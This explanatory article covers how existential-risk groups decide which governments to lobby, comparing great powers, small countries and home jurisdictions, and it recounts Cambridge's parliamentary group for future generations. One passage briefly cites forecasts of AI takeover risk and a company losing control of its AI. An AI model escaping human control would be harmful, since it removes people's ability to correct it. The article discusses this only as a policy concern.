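# How existential-risk research groups choose which governments to influence, and how local and national influence differ

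## The groups, the governments they approach and how influence is measured

Existential-risk research groups study dangers that could kill everyone or permanently wreck human civilisation, and many also try to persuade governments to act on them. Most are small organisations in the United States or the United Kingdom, too small to work on Washington, Brussels, Sacramento and Wellington at the same time. They have to choose based on which governments will listen, what powers those governments have, whether a policy is likely to last and whether other governments might copy it.

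An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in roughly this way in 2002. Global catastrophic risk is the broader category of risks of very great harm on a world scale, whether or not humanity could recover. There is no agreed threshold for how great the harm must be. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025) lists proposed thresholds, which include 10 million deaths (or 10 trillion dollars of losses), a tenth of the world's population and a quarter of it. Covid-19 killed between 7 and 20 million people, so it meets the first threshold on the higher estimates but falls far below the other two.

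The US Congress took a narrower view when it put both terms into law in 2022. The statute, quoted in Pielke's *Global Existential Risks*, defines an existential risk as the potential for an outcome "that would result in human extinction". That wording excludes a permanent world dictatorship, which many researchers would count as an existential risk.

Concern about existential risk goes back to the physicists who saw that their work on the atom was leading to nuclear weapons, but the organised field is much younger. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, now closed, opened in 2005, followed by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in 2011 and the Future of Life Institute in 2014. In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) counted about 10 documents on these risks for 2010 and more than 150 for 2023. Around a quarter of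 each year's output is about artificial intelligence.

### University centres, think tanks and campaign groups

CSER is the standard example of a university centre. Its staff write journal papers, but British universities also earn money and standing by influencing policy, because both the national assessment of university research (the Research Excellence Framework, or REF) and the main public funder reward it. The Royal Society of Edinburgh's *Rethinking Policy Impact* (2022) concluded that these rewards affect which research questions get priority. Individual researchers' career incentives favour publishing instead. In *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in the Field of Global Risk*, CSER's 2021 handbook on the subject, Rios Rojas, Richards and Rhodes observed that job and fellowship applications ask for peer-reviewed publications and have no section for policy work. They also urged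 colleagues to work out where "science advocacy" ends and "lobbying" begins. CSER's own submission to the 2021 REF had credited its "research and lobbying activity", which suggests that the centre had not settled the distinction itself.

Think tanks write mainly for officials. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, formerly Alpenglow, advises the UK government on extreme risks and introduces academics to civil servants who might use their work. Charity law limits the political activity of think tanks that are charities. The Charity Commission's *Campaigning and political activity guidance for charities*, which covers England and Wales, allows a charity to press for a change in the law that would serve its purposes. A charity may put all its resources into political activity for a time, but political activity cannot be its continuing and sole activity or the reason it exists.

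That last condition matters most to campaign groups such as ControlAI, which briefs lawmakers in several countries on the risk of extinction from AI. An organisation that exists only to win a particular law cannot be a charity in England and Wales, so it must take another legal form and forgo charitable tax relief. Charities may campaign, but their opponents can complain to the regulator. Before the Welsh and local elections of 2026, the Charity Commission promised in *Charities and campaigning* (2026) to assess every complaint, but said it would not be drawn into those that use the rules to attack legitimate work.

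### What each level of government can do

No level of government controls a whole catastrophic risk. The table gives one relevant power for each level and one gap.

| Level | A power it holds | A power it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| City | Plans for local emergencies; grants or refuses permission to build a laboratory or data centre | Cannot set rules for a company that operates elsewhere |
| State or devolved nation | A US state can pass safety laws for AI companies doing business there | Cannot stop Congress from overriding its law, which American lawyers call preemption |
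| Country | Controls its armed forces, borders and national risk assessment | Cannot bind other countries |
| European Union | Sets product rules for a market of 27 countries | Has no command over member states' armed forces or nuclear weapons |
| United Nations | The World Health Organization (WHO) can declare an international health emergency | Cannot make states follow the recommendations that come with the declaration |

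National governments hold most of the hard powers. Even inside NATO, they decide whether to fire their nuclear weapons. They can also order studies of the problem. U.S. law now requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the federal emergency agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk, and the research organisation RAND wrote the first one. Sundaram and Mani found that national and local authorities managed most of the response to Covid-19, with very little coordination between states.

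International bodies do better when countries' interests don't clash. When astronomers estimated that the asteroid 2024 YR4 had a more than 1% chance of hitting the Earth, an international warning network pooled observations until it could rule out an impact. The Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, bans a whole class of weapons but has no system for checking compliance.

After choosing a level of government, a group still has to find the right office. Most agencies deal with particular hazards, as Jehn and colleagues point out, and few have anyone responsible for catastrophic risk in general. A researcher with a finding about food supply after a nuclear war could reasonably approach the agriculture ministry, the defence ministry or the emergency planners, and each might say that another office is responsible.

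People in this field use "local" in two senses, which causes confusion. It can refer to a subnational government, such as California, the Scottish Parliament or a city council. It can also describe a group whose staff come from the jurisdiction they are trying to influence and mainly work there. A London organisation that flies people to Sacramento is working on a subnational government but is not a local group, while a New Zealand organisation that advises ministers in Wellington is a local group working on a national government. Arguments for one kind of local work therefore do not necessarily support the other.

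CSER's record shows that little of this work has involved subnational governments. Its 2021 handbook lists 51 organisations the centre had worked with, and none is the government of a city, state or devolved nation. UK government and parliamentary bodies (including the political parties) make up 23% of the 51, civil society another 23%, international organisations 20%, industry 18% and governments outside the UK 16%.

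### Six channels of influence

The same handbook is the most detailed published account of how a group in this field gets policymakers to listen. It draws largely on the centre's own people, through interviews with six researchers, a survey of nine and a focus group of 26. It also draws on conversations with one broker and one policymaker. The handbook is a good guide to procedure, but all six of its cases are successes, so it doesn't show how often the procedure fails.

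Anyone can submit written evidence to a committee, even without contacts, but the committee can ignore it. When a House of Lords committee published an open call for evidence on AI, CSER researchers split the drafting through a shared online document, listed established and new findings as bullet points, and drew diagrams of how the topics connected. They kept the final paper short. The team gave each follow-up question to the member who knew the subject and cleared the answer with the co-authors before sending it.

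Private briefings usually require an introduction. CSER advised the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of UK government, through a broker that made the connections and trained the researchers in the process. The researchers agreed an agenda, presented their recommendations from a script and supported their answers with evidence. Afterwards they could ask for the "action notes", which list the points officials had agreed to act on and are among the few documents that link a conversation to a decision. In *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in Global Risk*, Rios Rojas, Richards and colleagues (2024) recommend meeting one-to-one with a small number of legislators. They judge one politician who will spend energy on the issue to be far more valuable than several who would only vote the right way.

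CSER needed more patience with diplomats. Before negotiations on the Biological Weapons Convention, it found an expert who could say what was realistically achievable and talked to the parties separately. It then held a workshop where each participant spoke for five minutes and nobody was allowed to attribute remarks outside the room. The researchers wrote up the result in versions for different readers and submitted the report to the convention's UN staff.

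In the UK Parliament, an outside organisation can also serve as secretariat to an all-party parliamentary group (APPG), an informal cross-party group of MPs and peers. The organisers first write a short paper making the case for the group. They then build a database of parliamentarians and their interests, and approach them through existing contacts, cold emails and MPs' constituency surgeries. The group is formed once enough members from different parties have signed Parliament's standard form. The APPG for Future Generations began this way, with a paper by Cambridge students. The secretariat arranges meetings and writes briefings, so it sees members regularly. However, an APPG has no formal power to make law or question ministers.

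A bill begins with much the same paper and database. The group recruits a member willing to introduce the bill, finds money and campaigners to support it, and drafts the text with templates and help from parliamentary officials. Drafting a bill is easier than getting it passed. In both Westminster and Washington, most bills from individual members never become law, usually because the people who control the timetable have other priorities.

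Some groups go further and place staff in government. A funder or research group recruits and trains a specialist, and a ministry or legislator's office takes that person on for a fixed term. The host decides what the specialist works on, so the group gains access but gives up control. CSER has tried a milder approach with the WHO, reviewing methods for spotting emerging threats, designing a system around the organisation's needs through workshops and interviews, and coaching staff through its first use. CSER and the WHO also co-authored two publications, which helped gain the organisation's support.

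The remaining channel is drafting technical standards and codes of practice. A group applies for a seat or answers a call for participants, then comments on drafts and argues over wording until the committee settles on a text. CSER lists its contribution to *Ethically Aligned Design*, a report on AI from the engineers' association IEEE, among its achievements. Such texts are voluntary, so their force depends on whether a law or a regulator relies on them.

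### Where the researchers are

A group's choice of government starts with where its people live. Jehn and colleagues searched an open database of publications for "global catastrophic risk" and "existential risk", found 3,437 documents and narrowed them to 1,105 relevant ones. Researchers in the United States and the United Kingdom contribute around 60% of the publications. Those in Germany, Australia and Canada also contribute substantially, and very little comes from outside the rich countries of the OECD. Almost all of the field's conferences are in the US and UK, which makes it harder for people elsewhere to join.

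Sundaram and Mani ran a cruder search of English-language literature in a different database and found similar shares: 64.8% for the US and UK, 38.8% for other European countries, 3.6% for southern and south-east Asia, 3.4% for South America and 1.1% for Africa. The shares total more than 100%, presumably because a paper with authors in two regions counts in both. Sundaram and Mani also write that no institution in Asia or Africa focuses explicitly on these risks. That claim looks too strong, since their appendix lists centres at Kyoto University and Peking University among the institutes mainly dedicated to such risks.

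Both searches measure academic publishing. They don't count lobbyists, and they miss a good deal of the field's work, which circulates as reports, forum posts and shared documents. Still, based on these figures, an official in Nairobi or Lima who wants advice on catastrophic risk will probably have to ask a foreigner, and Jehn and colleagues recommend regional research hubs for that reason.

### From meetings to changed practice

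Groups report their influence in different units, such as meetings held or laws passed. The University of Cambridge's guide for researchers, *How to Evidence and Record Policy Impact*, arranges them in a chain that runs from inputs to outputs, outcomes and impact. In lobbying, the input is staff time, which goes into an activity such as twenty meetings with legislators. The activity may lead to an output, such as a bill. An outcome follows only if somebody behaves differently, for instance if a company starts testing its models before release or a ministry starts stockpiling food. Impact would be a smaller risk of catastrophe, which nobody can observe directly.

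Most of what a group can document comes early in the chain. The guide lists suitable evidence, including citations in government reports and parliamentary debates, recorded changes to laws or guidelines, seats on official committees and written testimony from policymakers. Testimony should be treated with some care because the guide advises researchers to warn policymakers early that they may later ask for it, so it often comes from a friendly policymaker responding to a request. British universities also have a financial interest in the result.

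Evaluators can trace the link between research and policy by starting from the research and following it into policy (forward mapping), or by starting from the policy and working back to what influenced it (backward mapping). Backward mapping seems the harder test for a lobbying group, because it also takes in other influences, such as other groups, ministers' own reasons and scandals in the news at the time. According to Fast Track Impact, a training company for researchers, attribution is usually indirect or partial, and most evaluators ask only whether the research made a significant contribution.

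Neither source turns this into a percentage, but the arithmetic is simple. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the group. Take an invented case in which a bill had a 30% chance of passing with the group's work and a 20% chance without it. The counterfactual impact on passage is 10 percentage points. If the bill does pass, the chance that the group made the difference is

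(30 − 20) / 30 ≈ 33%,

provided its work never hurt the bill's chances. Suppose too that half of such laws change what companies actually do. Then the group added only 5 percentage points to the chance of changed practice.

Attribution differs from counterfactual impact because it divides the credit for an outcome into shares that must add up to 100%. Suppose two groups worked on a bill that passed. If the bill needed both groups to pass, each can truthfully claim a counterfactual impact of 100%, while an even split of the credit gives each 50%. If either group could have got the bill passed alone, each has a counterfactual impact of zero but still gets 50% of the credit. A funder who adds up the counterfactual impact claimed by all its grantees may therefore count one law twice or not at all.

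The 20% is the weak point, because nobody could observe what would have happened without the group. The checklist by Rios Rojas and colleagues asks researchers to consider this, and whether they made a bigger change more likely. Yet their list of achievements includes the establishment of the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body, with no estimate of how much Cambridge contributed. A range would be more honest than a single figure, and it should be supported by evidence such as how similar bills fared without the group, which clauses changed after its briefing and what the bill's opponents remember. If a law was coming anyway, it makes sense to measure how much sooner it arrived because of the group, for example two years.

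The Cambridge indicators also don't measure whether a policy survives the next election, or policy diffusion, in which one government's decision affects another's. Both matter a great deal when choosing which government to influence. Diffusion may be the main reason to work in a small country that has little direct power over a risk.

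## Arguments for working in large powers, at home or in small countries

Much of the debate over where existential-risk groups should work is about how to weigh their access to a government against that government's power to affect the risk. A small country can be easy to influence but still be the wrong place to work if nothing it does affects the risk. The rest of the debate is about whether countries copy each other's policies, and in particular whether a law passed in Norway or New Zealand makes a similar law more likely in the United States.

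### The case for large powers

Few countries have the technologies that could cause a global catastrophe. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and companies in two of them, the United States and China, build nearly all of the most capable AI systems. A law on how companies train such systems has far more effect in the United States than in Portugal. Because the dangerous technologies are concentrated in the largest and richest countries, influencing the government of a country with twice the population may have much more than twice the effect on the risk.

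The argument for working in large powers is weaker for policies that fund something the whole world can use. If Denmark funds a new vaccine, patients in Brazil can benefit as much as if the United States had funded it. The value of such a policy is roughly proportional to the money spent. Fewer lobbyists also compete for a minister's attention in Denmark than in the United States. Luxembourg, Norway, Sweden and Denmark are among the most generous donors of foreign aid relative to national income, so self-interest does not reliably predict whether small countries will fund work that mostly benefits foreigners.

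AI could lead to an extreme concentration of power. The research organisation Forethought thinks US companies will probably develop superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) in US data centres and under US jurisdiction. It considers the possibility that the US would then produce 99% of world GDP. Anyone who accepts that forecast has a strong reason to work on American policy, even if their chance of success is low.

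In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), the head of the French think tank CeSIA focuses on individuals rather than countries. On this view, about 100 people worldwide set the direction of AI policy, surrounded by about 1,000 staffers, cabinet advisers, think-tank experts and leading journalists. A president is hard to reach and tends to hold something like the average of his advisers' opinions, so a group has to persuade the advisers. The author estimates that most of the influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk.

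These figures are one advocate's guesses, and the author admits an interest, since CeSIA does this kind of work. The people in question aren't all in Washington and Beijing, and the author's own experience is mainly in European and multilateral institutions. A postscript makes the link to the great powers by discussing *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The plan depends on the US and China reaching an agreement by 2029. Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on it, puts the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if governments try no harder than they do now and about 19% under the plan. If those numbers are roughly right, even a tiny chance of helping to bring about the agreement is very valuable, and officials in Washington and Beijing matter more than officials anywhere else.

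### The case for small countries and home ground

Iceland's parliament has 63 members for fewer than 400,000 people, or about one for every 6,000, compared with about one for every 780,000 in the US House of Representatives. In a small capital, ministers, officials and lobbyists often know each other, so a few introductions may be enough to reach most of the influential people. Some future leaders can also be reached through party youth wings before they have any power. As of 2021, every Norwegian prime minister of the previous 30 years had been a member of one.

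This kind of access gets a group a meeting, but the minister may not act, and the country may have no power over the risk. Supporters of work in small countries make three further arguments about what those countries can do for others.

One argument for working in small countries such as the Nordic ones is that they are good places to test policies. The Nordic countries score at or above the 90th percentile on most international measures of government effectiveness, political stability and control of corruption. When a policy fails there, poor administration is less likely to be the cause, so the failure is better evidence about the policy itself. Generous welfare systems also limit the harm to citizens. Supporters compare this to funding a start-up in stages, so that a bad idea fails before much money has been spent on it.

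A policy that works in a small country can serve as a template for larger ones, where lobbyists can point to an existing law and its recorded costs and effects. Small countries can also promote a policy through diplomacy. They have the same vote as the United States in the UN General Assembly, and four of the nine UN secretaries-general so far have come from countries with fewer than 11 million people. Gro Harlem Brundtland of Norway chaired the commission that made "sustainable development" a standard term in the 1980s.

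*Longtermist reasons to work for innovative governments* (2020) argues that some people who give great weight to the far future should join the governments most willing to try new institutions, because many ideas for such institutions need a real government to test them. Most people with this outlook instead seek posts in the most powerful governments or design new institutions on paper. There is no particular reason to expect the most powerful governments to be the most innovative. The main historical example is the spread of environment ministries and agencies across countries in the 1970s. Later governments ran less risk than the pioneers because they could see that the institution worked.

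Evidence is mixed on whether innovative governments are more willing to protect future generations. A reader commenting on the proposal cited a small study by Michael Rose that found that countries that had recently changed their constitutions were no more likely to create powerful representatives for future generations. The same reader noted that Jane Davidson, a former Welsh minister, credits the Welsh government's innovative character for its Well-being of Future Generations Act.

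People often confuse the argument for working at home with the argument for working in small countries. A lobbyist's most useful assets are contacts, knowledge of the political culture and a sense of which officials draft policy. These take years to acquire and lose most of their value abroad. A Norwegian may therefore achieve more in Oslo than in Washington, but by the same reasoning an American should stay in the United States. The argument favours small countries only for people who already live in them. It suggests that funders should look for capable people who could do this work and ask what they can influence from where they live.

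Some people outside the usual centres seem to have few ways to contribute. In *Is safe AI development intractable for middle powers?*, a Canadian describes struggling to find any option other than winning a highly competitive job at an American organisation. *Two ways non-U.S. folks can contribute to AI going well* recommends that people in this position work on national policy or research the technical questions that governments need to answer before they can regulate AI. Such research can be done almost anywhere.

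### Objections to relying on small countries

The strongest objection to working in small countries is that policymakers in great powers look first for models at home. An American governor or member of Congress is more likely to copy a US state than a Nordic country, and Chinese officials are more likely to copy a Chinese province. Supporters of the small-country approach accept this, but reply that their reasoning also favours work in US states. They also argue that states can't provide models for policies that only national governments control, such as foreign policy, and that foreign examples sometimes motivate people in a way that domestic ones don't. In 2021, for example, General Motors ran a television advertisement urging Americans to overtake Norway in electric cars, but an advertisement is weak evidence that Congress would copy a Norwegian law.

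Another objection is that a policy may work in the Nordic countries because they are unusually stable, trusting and homogeneous. Supporters answer that a policy should pass an easy test before it faces harder ones. This is a sensible way to discard bad ideas, but success in Norway is much weaker evidence that a policy would work in the United States. Wider data are another reason for caution. *Is there a size premium for nations?* (Damijan, Damijan and Parcero, 2024) compared some 200 countries over about 50 years. Small countries were richer and more careful with public money, but they had larger governments relative to their economies, paid more per person for essential public goods and had more volatile growth. It concluded that medium-sized and large countries may be of little use in predicting how small ones will perform. The reverse is probably true as well.

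A third difficulty is that much of the important work on AI over the next decade or two may consist of executive decisions, not legislation. The United States can model a law on a Norwegian one, but it can't copy a Norwegian minister's good judgement in a crisis. Policies may also take too long to spread from one country to another. Supporters largely concede both points, and agree that someone worried about a specific and urgent danger may do better working directly in the countries that matter most.

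Nordic governments may not need help from existential-risk groups. They have able civil servants and plenty of money, so an outside group's advice might add little. Norway already limits withdrawals from its oil fund for the sake of future generations, and in 2017 it cut the limit from 4% to 3% a year with support from nearly all the major parties. Sceptics call this ordinary good government that didn't require an existential-risk group. Supporters see it as a sign that such governments would be receptive, and say that specialists can still offer knowledge of risks that general civil servants have no time to study. Both readings are plausible, but if the sceptics are right, the groups might make little difference in such countries even where the policies are excellent.

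In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (January 2026), Leicht argues that outside attempts to constrain American AI development do harm as well as fail. Leicht is writing about middle powers, which have some international weight but far less than the US or China. Leicht argues that foreign regulation of technology worked best when mid-level officials handled it and few politicians were watching, but AI is now too prominent for that. Opponents in Washington can dismiss a safety proposal as "European-style", and American safety advocates must then defend themselves against charges of importing foreign rules, so a foreign law could make an American one less likely.

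### How policies spread from one government to another

Political scientists usually explain policy diffusion by four mechanisms, although the names vary. In learning, a government adopts a policy because it appears to have worked elsewhere. In competition, a government responds to the economic effects of its neighbours' policies, for instance because it fears losing business to them. In imitation, a government copies another to resemble it, with little attention to whether the policy works. In coercion, a stronger government or an international body applies pressure through sanctions, conditions on money or overriding laws. *Transnational diffusion* uses the same four categories for the spread of policies between countries, but calls imitation "emulation".

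Laws can spread horizontally between governments at the same level (from Denmark to Sweden, for example) or vertically between levels (from a city to a state).

Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, separated the four mechanisms statistically. They followed three kinds of smoking restriction across the 675 largest US cities from 1975 to 2000 and estimated each city's odds of adopting a restriction in a given year. They measured learning as the share of people in the state's other cities whom a similar law already covered, since officials can learn more from a policy that more places have tried. When that share rose by 10 percentage points, the odds of adoption rose by 49%. In a model that includes all four mechanisms, their estimates imply an increase of about 38%.

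Cities were less likely to adopt a restriction when neighbours within 10 miles had none, because their officials had reason to fear that customers would cross the boundary. Similarly, a government that regulates AI before rival countries do may worry that companies will leave. The European Union is a partial exception because its market is so large that companies may follow its rules elsewhere, which is known as the Brussels effect.

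Shipan and Volden tested for imitation by checking whether each city's nearest bigger neighbour had adopted the same restriction. If it had, the city was three times as likely to adopt it too. Much of this effect was learning, though, and the odds were only about 58% higher once the model included the other mechanisms. Imitation also faded quickly. When they looked at what neighbours had done two years earlier, the estimated effect of imitation fell by nearly half, while the effects of learning and competition fell by less than a quarter.

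The 2008 study measured how long a neighbour's example went on influencing other cities, and it notes that few cities repealed their restrictions. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Health policy diffusion both horizontal and vertical* misdescribes this finding as showing that copied laws were short-lived.

State governments could coerce cities over smoking policy. A state smoking law reduced the odds of a similar city law by 26%, and a state law that barred cities from going further reduced them by 94%. Competition from neighbours had a much smaller effect. National governments have no higher government above them, but powerful ones can still coerce others. After Britain abolished its own slave trade in 1807, it pressed other governments to follow, and in 1815 it obtained a declaration against the trade from the powers meeting at the Congress of Vienna. Britain could do this because of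 its navy and its money, so the episode supports working in large powers at least as much as it shows what one country's example can achieve.

Local policies can also spread to higher levels of government. Shipan and Volden (2006), in *Bottom-Up Federalism*, asked whether local smoking laws made state laws more likely, by building momentum (a snowball effect), or less likely, by relieving the demand for action (a pressure valve). According to the Ford School of Public Policy, local policies spread to the state level where legislatures were professional and health advocates had strong networks. A group that hopes its local success will spread therefore probably needs allies in the places it wants to reach.

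The city results partly weigh against the small-country strategy, because smaller cities imitated larger ones, and the larger a city was, the less it imitated. On the 2008 estimates, the imitation effect would disappear in a city of about 1.2 million people. National governments also tend to imitate those with higher status or better social and economic results. A Nordic country's reputation may therefore persuade poorer countries to copy it, but is unlikely to persuade the United States. However, larger cities were better at learning, so a small country that wants to influence a big one has to produce evidence.

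It is hard to show that a policy reduces catastrophic risk. After a smoking ban, a city can measure whether fewer people smoke and whether restaurants lose money, but nobody can directly observe a fall in the risk of an engineered pandemic. In the discussion of *Longtermist reasons to work for innovative governments*, a former government official recalled that people in government would ask what other countries did when considering a major new policy. The official later tried to get foreign policies adopted while working outside government, and found it hard. The official suspected that policies spread more easily when the evidence is concrete, when a shock such as the Fukushima nuclear accident forces governments to learn, or when the policy is a gesture that costs almost nothing, such as declaring a climate emergency.

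Similar laws in two countries don't always mean that one country influenced the other. Wolman (2009) distinguishes policy transfer, where a government knows about another's policy, from convergence, where governments facing similar problems arrive at similar policies independently. If Norway and the US both pass an AI law after the same accident, a group in Oslo can't count the American law as its own work. Marsh and Sharman (2009), in *Policy diffusion and policy transfer*, observe that research on diffusion emphasises structures while research on transfer emphasises the people involved, and argue that each needs the other. A lobbying group works on transfer, but its chances depend partly on structures such as relative size and trade.

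American cities share a language, a legal system and a national press, and the smoking policies were demonstrably effective. A small country and a great power do not share a language, legal system or press, and the policies that might spread from one to the other often have not been shown to work. Supporters of Nordic work have counted the language barrier as a benefit, because news of a failed policy might not reach the English-speaking world, where it could damage the movement's reputation. The same barrier would slow news of a success unless people in both places deliberately shared it.

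### How much copying would be enough

A simple model shows how likely copying must be for a small country to be the better choice. The value of trying to pass a policy there is

Value = p × (S + qL).

Here p is the chance of success, S is what the policy would achieve directly, L is what it would achieve in a large power, and q is the chance that the large power copies it. The value of working in the large power itself is the chance of success there multiplied by L.

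The following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose the stakes in the large power are 40 units and a group has a 0.5% chance of success there. The value is 0.005 × 40 = 0.2. In the small country the group has a 10% chance, but the direct stakes are only 0.2. Without any copying the value is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, a tenth as much. For the small country to do better,

0.1 × (0.2 + 40q) > 0.2,

which means that q must exceed 4.5%.

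Working in the small country is better if q, the chance that the large power copies it, is greater than the large power's chance of success divided by the small country's, minus the small country's direct stakes divided by the large power's. In the example, the threshold is 0.5/10 − 0.2/40, or 5% − 0.5% = 4.5%. The small country's own stakes hardly affect the answer. If success is 20 times as likely there, the threshold is a little under one in 20. Doubling the chance of success in the large power to 1% raises the threshold to 9.5%.

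The example gives the large power 200 times the small country's stakes, although the United States has only about 60 times Norway's population, because of the argument that influence rises faster than size. If the stakes were proportional to population, as they might be for medical research, the threshold would fall to about 3.3%. Copying would then be unnecessary only if success were more than 60 times as likely in the small country as in the large power.

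Home advantage can change the result much more. A Norwegian might have a 10% chance of success in Oslo but only 0.1% in Washington, where they lack contacts. With the original stakes, the threshold for that person is just 0.5%. The reverse would hold for an experienced Washington lobbyist who speaks no Norwegian. Two people could therefore agree on all the facts about the two countries and still be right to work in different ones.

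q has to measure how much more likely the large power is to act because the small country acted first. Nobody has a good estimate of q for catastrophic-risk policy. If Leicht is right about the backlash against European-style rules, q could be negative for some AI policies.

The model's most serious omission is time. Suppose q is 9% in the long run, twice the threshold, but half of that chance falls after the danger has arrived. The useful part of q is then only 4.5%, and the small country's advantage disappears. A delay of 15 years may not matter much for a risk that will last a century, such as a supervolcanic eruption, but it rules the approach out for an agreement that has to be in place by 2029. Much of the disagreement over small countries therefore comes from different views about AI timelines.

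The model also assumes that both attempts cost the same, that the policy survives and that a copy is as strong as the original. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the error could favour either side. A campaign in Washington may cost far more than one in Oslo, which favours working in the small country, but legislators often weaken a policy when they copy it, which favours working in the large power directly. The model also leaves out copying by third countries and lessons from failed policies, both of which would strengthen the case for small countries.

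### How the kind of risk changes the answer

Economists call protection from a global catastrophe a global public good because nobody can exclude other countries from it and one country's benefit doesn't reduce another's. Such goods differ in whether everyone's protection depends on the largest single effort (a best-shot good), the smallest (a weakest-link good), or the sum of all countries' efforts (an additive good).

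Suppose three countries make efforts of 10, 4 and 1, and a group can persuade the last to raise its effort to 3.

| Kind of good | Protection before | Protection after |
|---|---|---|
| Best-shot (the largest effort) | 10 | 10 |
| Weakest-link (the smallest effort) | 1 | 3 |
| Additive (the sum) | 15 | 17 |

Asteroid deflection is a best-shot good because one country's success protects every country, including those that paid nothing. A group concerned about asteroids should therefore work with the few governments that have large space programmes, since a second, weaker deflection programme in a small country would add little.

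Smallpox eradication was a weakest-link good. As long as the virus was circulating in one country, every other country had to keep vaccinating or accept the danger. By the time of the last natural case, in Somalia in 1977, further effort in Washington was useful mainly for helping the places where the disease remained. The weakest link is seldom a well-governed Nordic country, so this reasoning favours working with governments that have weak health systems, where existential-risk groups have very few staff, over the usual small-country strategy.

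Reducing one hazard can require more than one kind of public good. Preventing an engineered pandemic looks like a weakest-link problem, because someone who wants dangerous genetic material can order it from a country whose companies don't check their customers. As of mid-2026, no country had made such checks compulsory, according to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. Developing a vaccine is closer to a best-shot good, if the country with the best vaccine shares it. A small country with a strong biotechnology industry could therefore matter both as a possible weak link and as a possible vaccine developer.

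Some writers also treat AI safety as a weakest-link good, since one careless developer could endanger everyone. For now, the only links that matter are places where a company can build the most capable systems. In a country with no such company, stricter rules don't strengthen the weakest link, and lax rules do little harm. That would change if training dangerous systems became cheap, or if companies could easily move to a permissive country. Safety research is more like a best-shot good, because developers everywhere can use a good technique once someone publishes it.

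Much preparation is worthwhile even if no other country copies it. Norway's seed vault on Svalbard stores crop seeds from around the world, so other countries can benefit without building their own vaults. In the model, S can therefore be large in a small country with the right policy.

Leicht wants safety advocates in middle powers to concentrate on helping their governments defend against criminals and terrorists who misuse AI, and cope if AI takes over much of the work and the profits go to American companies. Leicht warns that middle powers in serious economic trouble could destabilise the world, for instance by using their position in the computer-chip supply chain to try to halt AI development. This agenda doesn't depend on the United States copying other countries' policies, and it gives ministers a reason to listen because it concerns their own voters. But it would do little to stop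 an American or Chinese company from losing control of its own AI system, the danger many existential-risk groups worry about most.

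## Cambridge researchers and the UK Parliament's group for future generations

Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) began their efforts to influence legislatures with the nearest one, the UK Parliament. They argued that politicians neglect dangers that will mostly fall on people not yet born, because those people have no vote. In 2017, CSER announced the All-Party Parliamentary Group (APPG) for Future Generations to challenge short-termism and improve discussion of "future generations, and hence existential risk". But concern for future generations does not necessarily lead to concern about existential risk, since an MP can care about future generations and think only of pensions or the climate.

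The idea came from three members of a Cambridge student society, Natalie Jones, Mark O'Brien and Thomas Ryan, who had compared the ways other countries represent future generations. They chose an APPG for Britain because it would have direct access to politicians, stay independent of the government and need no new law. Getting started was easy, partly because of local connections. CSER's co-founder Martin Rees already sat in the House of Lords and became an officer of the group, and its first chair was Daniel Zeichner, the MP for Cambridge. At the public launch in January 2018, CSER counted seventeen other MPs and peers in the group.

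The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) hosted the group's secretariat, which students ran. By March 2019 the group had 23 members and was holding an event about every three months, but few parliamentarians came.

### Paid staff and a longer list of members

In late 2018 the students chose Sam Hilton and Caroline Baylon as their successors. Hilton had spent five years in the civil service, partly on nuclear safety, and Baylon had worked on defence and foresight. Hilton, posting on the Effective Altruism Forum as weeatquince (2025), later reviewed the results in *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective* and put the starting budget at about £30,000.

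The secretariat spent £38,000 in the 15 months to May 2020, according to the first impact report of the APPG for Future Generations. By the report's estimate, the cost would have been about £80,000 if the two employees had earned what they could get elsewhere. The secretariat spent £63,500 over the next 13 months, which included pay for a third, junior employee, Natasha Brian. Most of the money came from funders concerned with existential risk. By June 2022 the group had received more than $250,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and more than $60,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, according to the EA Forum's *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations*.

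Hilton compared the work to a personal assistant's job with some strategy added. The staff booked rooms, invited speakers and drafted articles, while the politicians held the meetings and gave the interviews.

The group's membership rose from 23 in March 2019 to 100 in January 2021, but these figures make it look stronger than it was. Brian and Hilton (2021), in *APPG for Future Generations Impact Report 2020 − 2021*, gave the median attendance at events as 13 parliamentarians and judged seven MPs to be highly engaged. Those seven mattered more than the other members because the secretariat could only change policy through politicians willing to spend time on it. The membership was at least well balanced between the main parties, with 38 Labour and 29 Conservative parliamentarians in June 2021, when the Conservatives were in government.

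### A bill on the Welsh model

The group's most public campaign was for a UK law modelled on the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015. The Welsh Act requires public bodies to set well-being objectives, take steps towards them, and consider the long term when making decisions. A Future Generations Commissioner advises these bodies and monitors their progress, and the Auditor General for Wales examines each one at least once every five years. However, the commissioner cannot force a public body to change a decision, and the economist Calvin Jones told a Scottish committee that bodies can "tick-box their way around" the Act.

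John Bird, founder of *The Big Issue* magazine and a member of the House of Lords, became the group's co-chair in February 2019 and led the campaign. His bill would have set well-being goals for the whole UK and required ministers to report on progress towards them. It was also more clearly connected to catastrophic risk than the Welsh Act. Wera Hobhouse, a Liberal Democrat MP, told the Commons that it would require governments to publish a national risk assessment covering the next 25 years after every general election.

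Labour and the Greens promised a similar law in their 2019 manifestos, but the Conservatives won. The new government said in March 2020 that it could not support Bird's bill as it stood. The secretariat then helped redraft it for a Conservative parliament and found a Conservative MP, Simon Fell, to take up a version in the Commons. During a week of online meetings in January 2021, 66 MPs from eight parties talked to young supporters of the bill. Sixteen parliamentarians then signed a letter to the prime minister. The group later wrote to the Attorney General and was told that existing mechanisms were sufficient.

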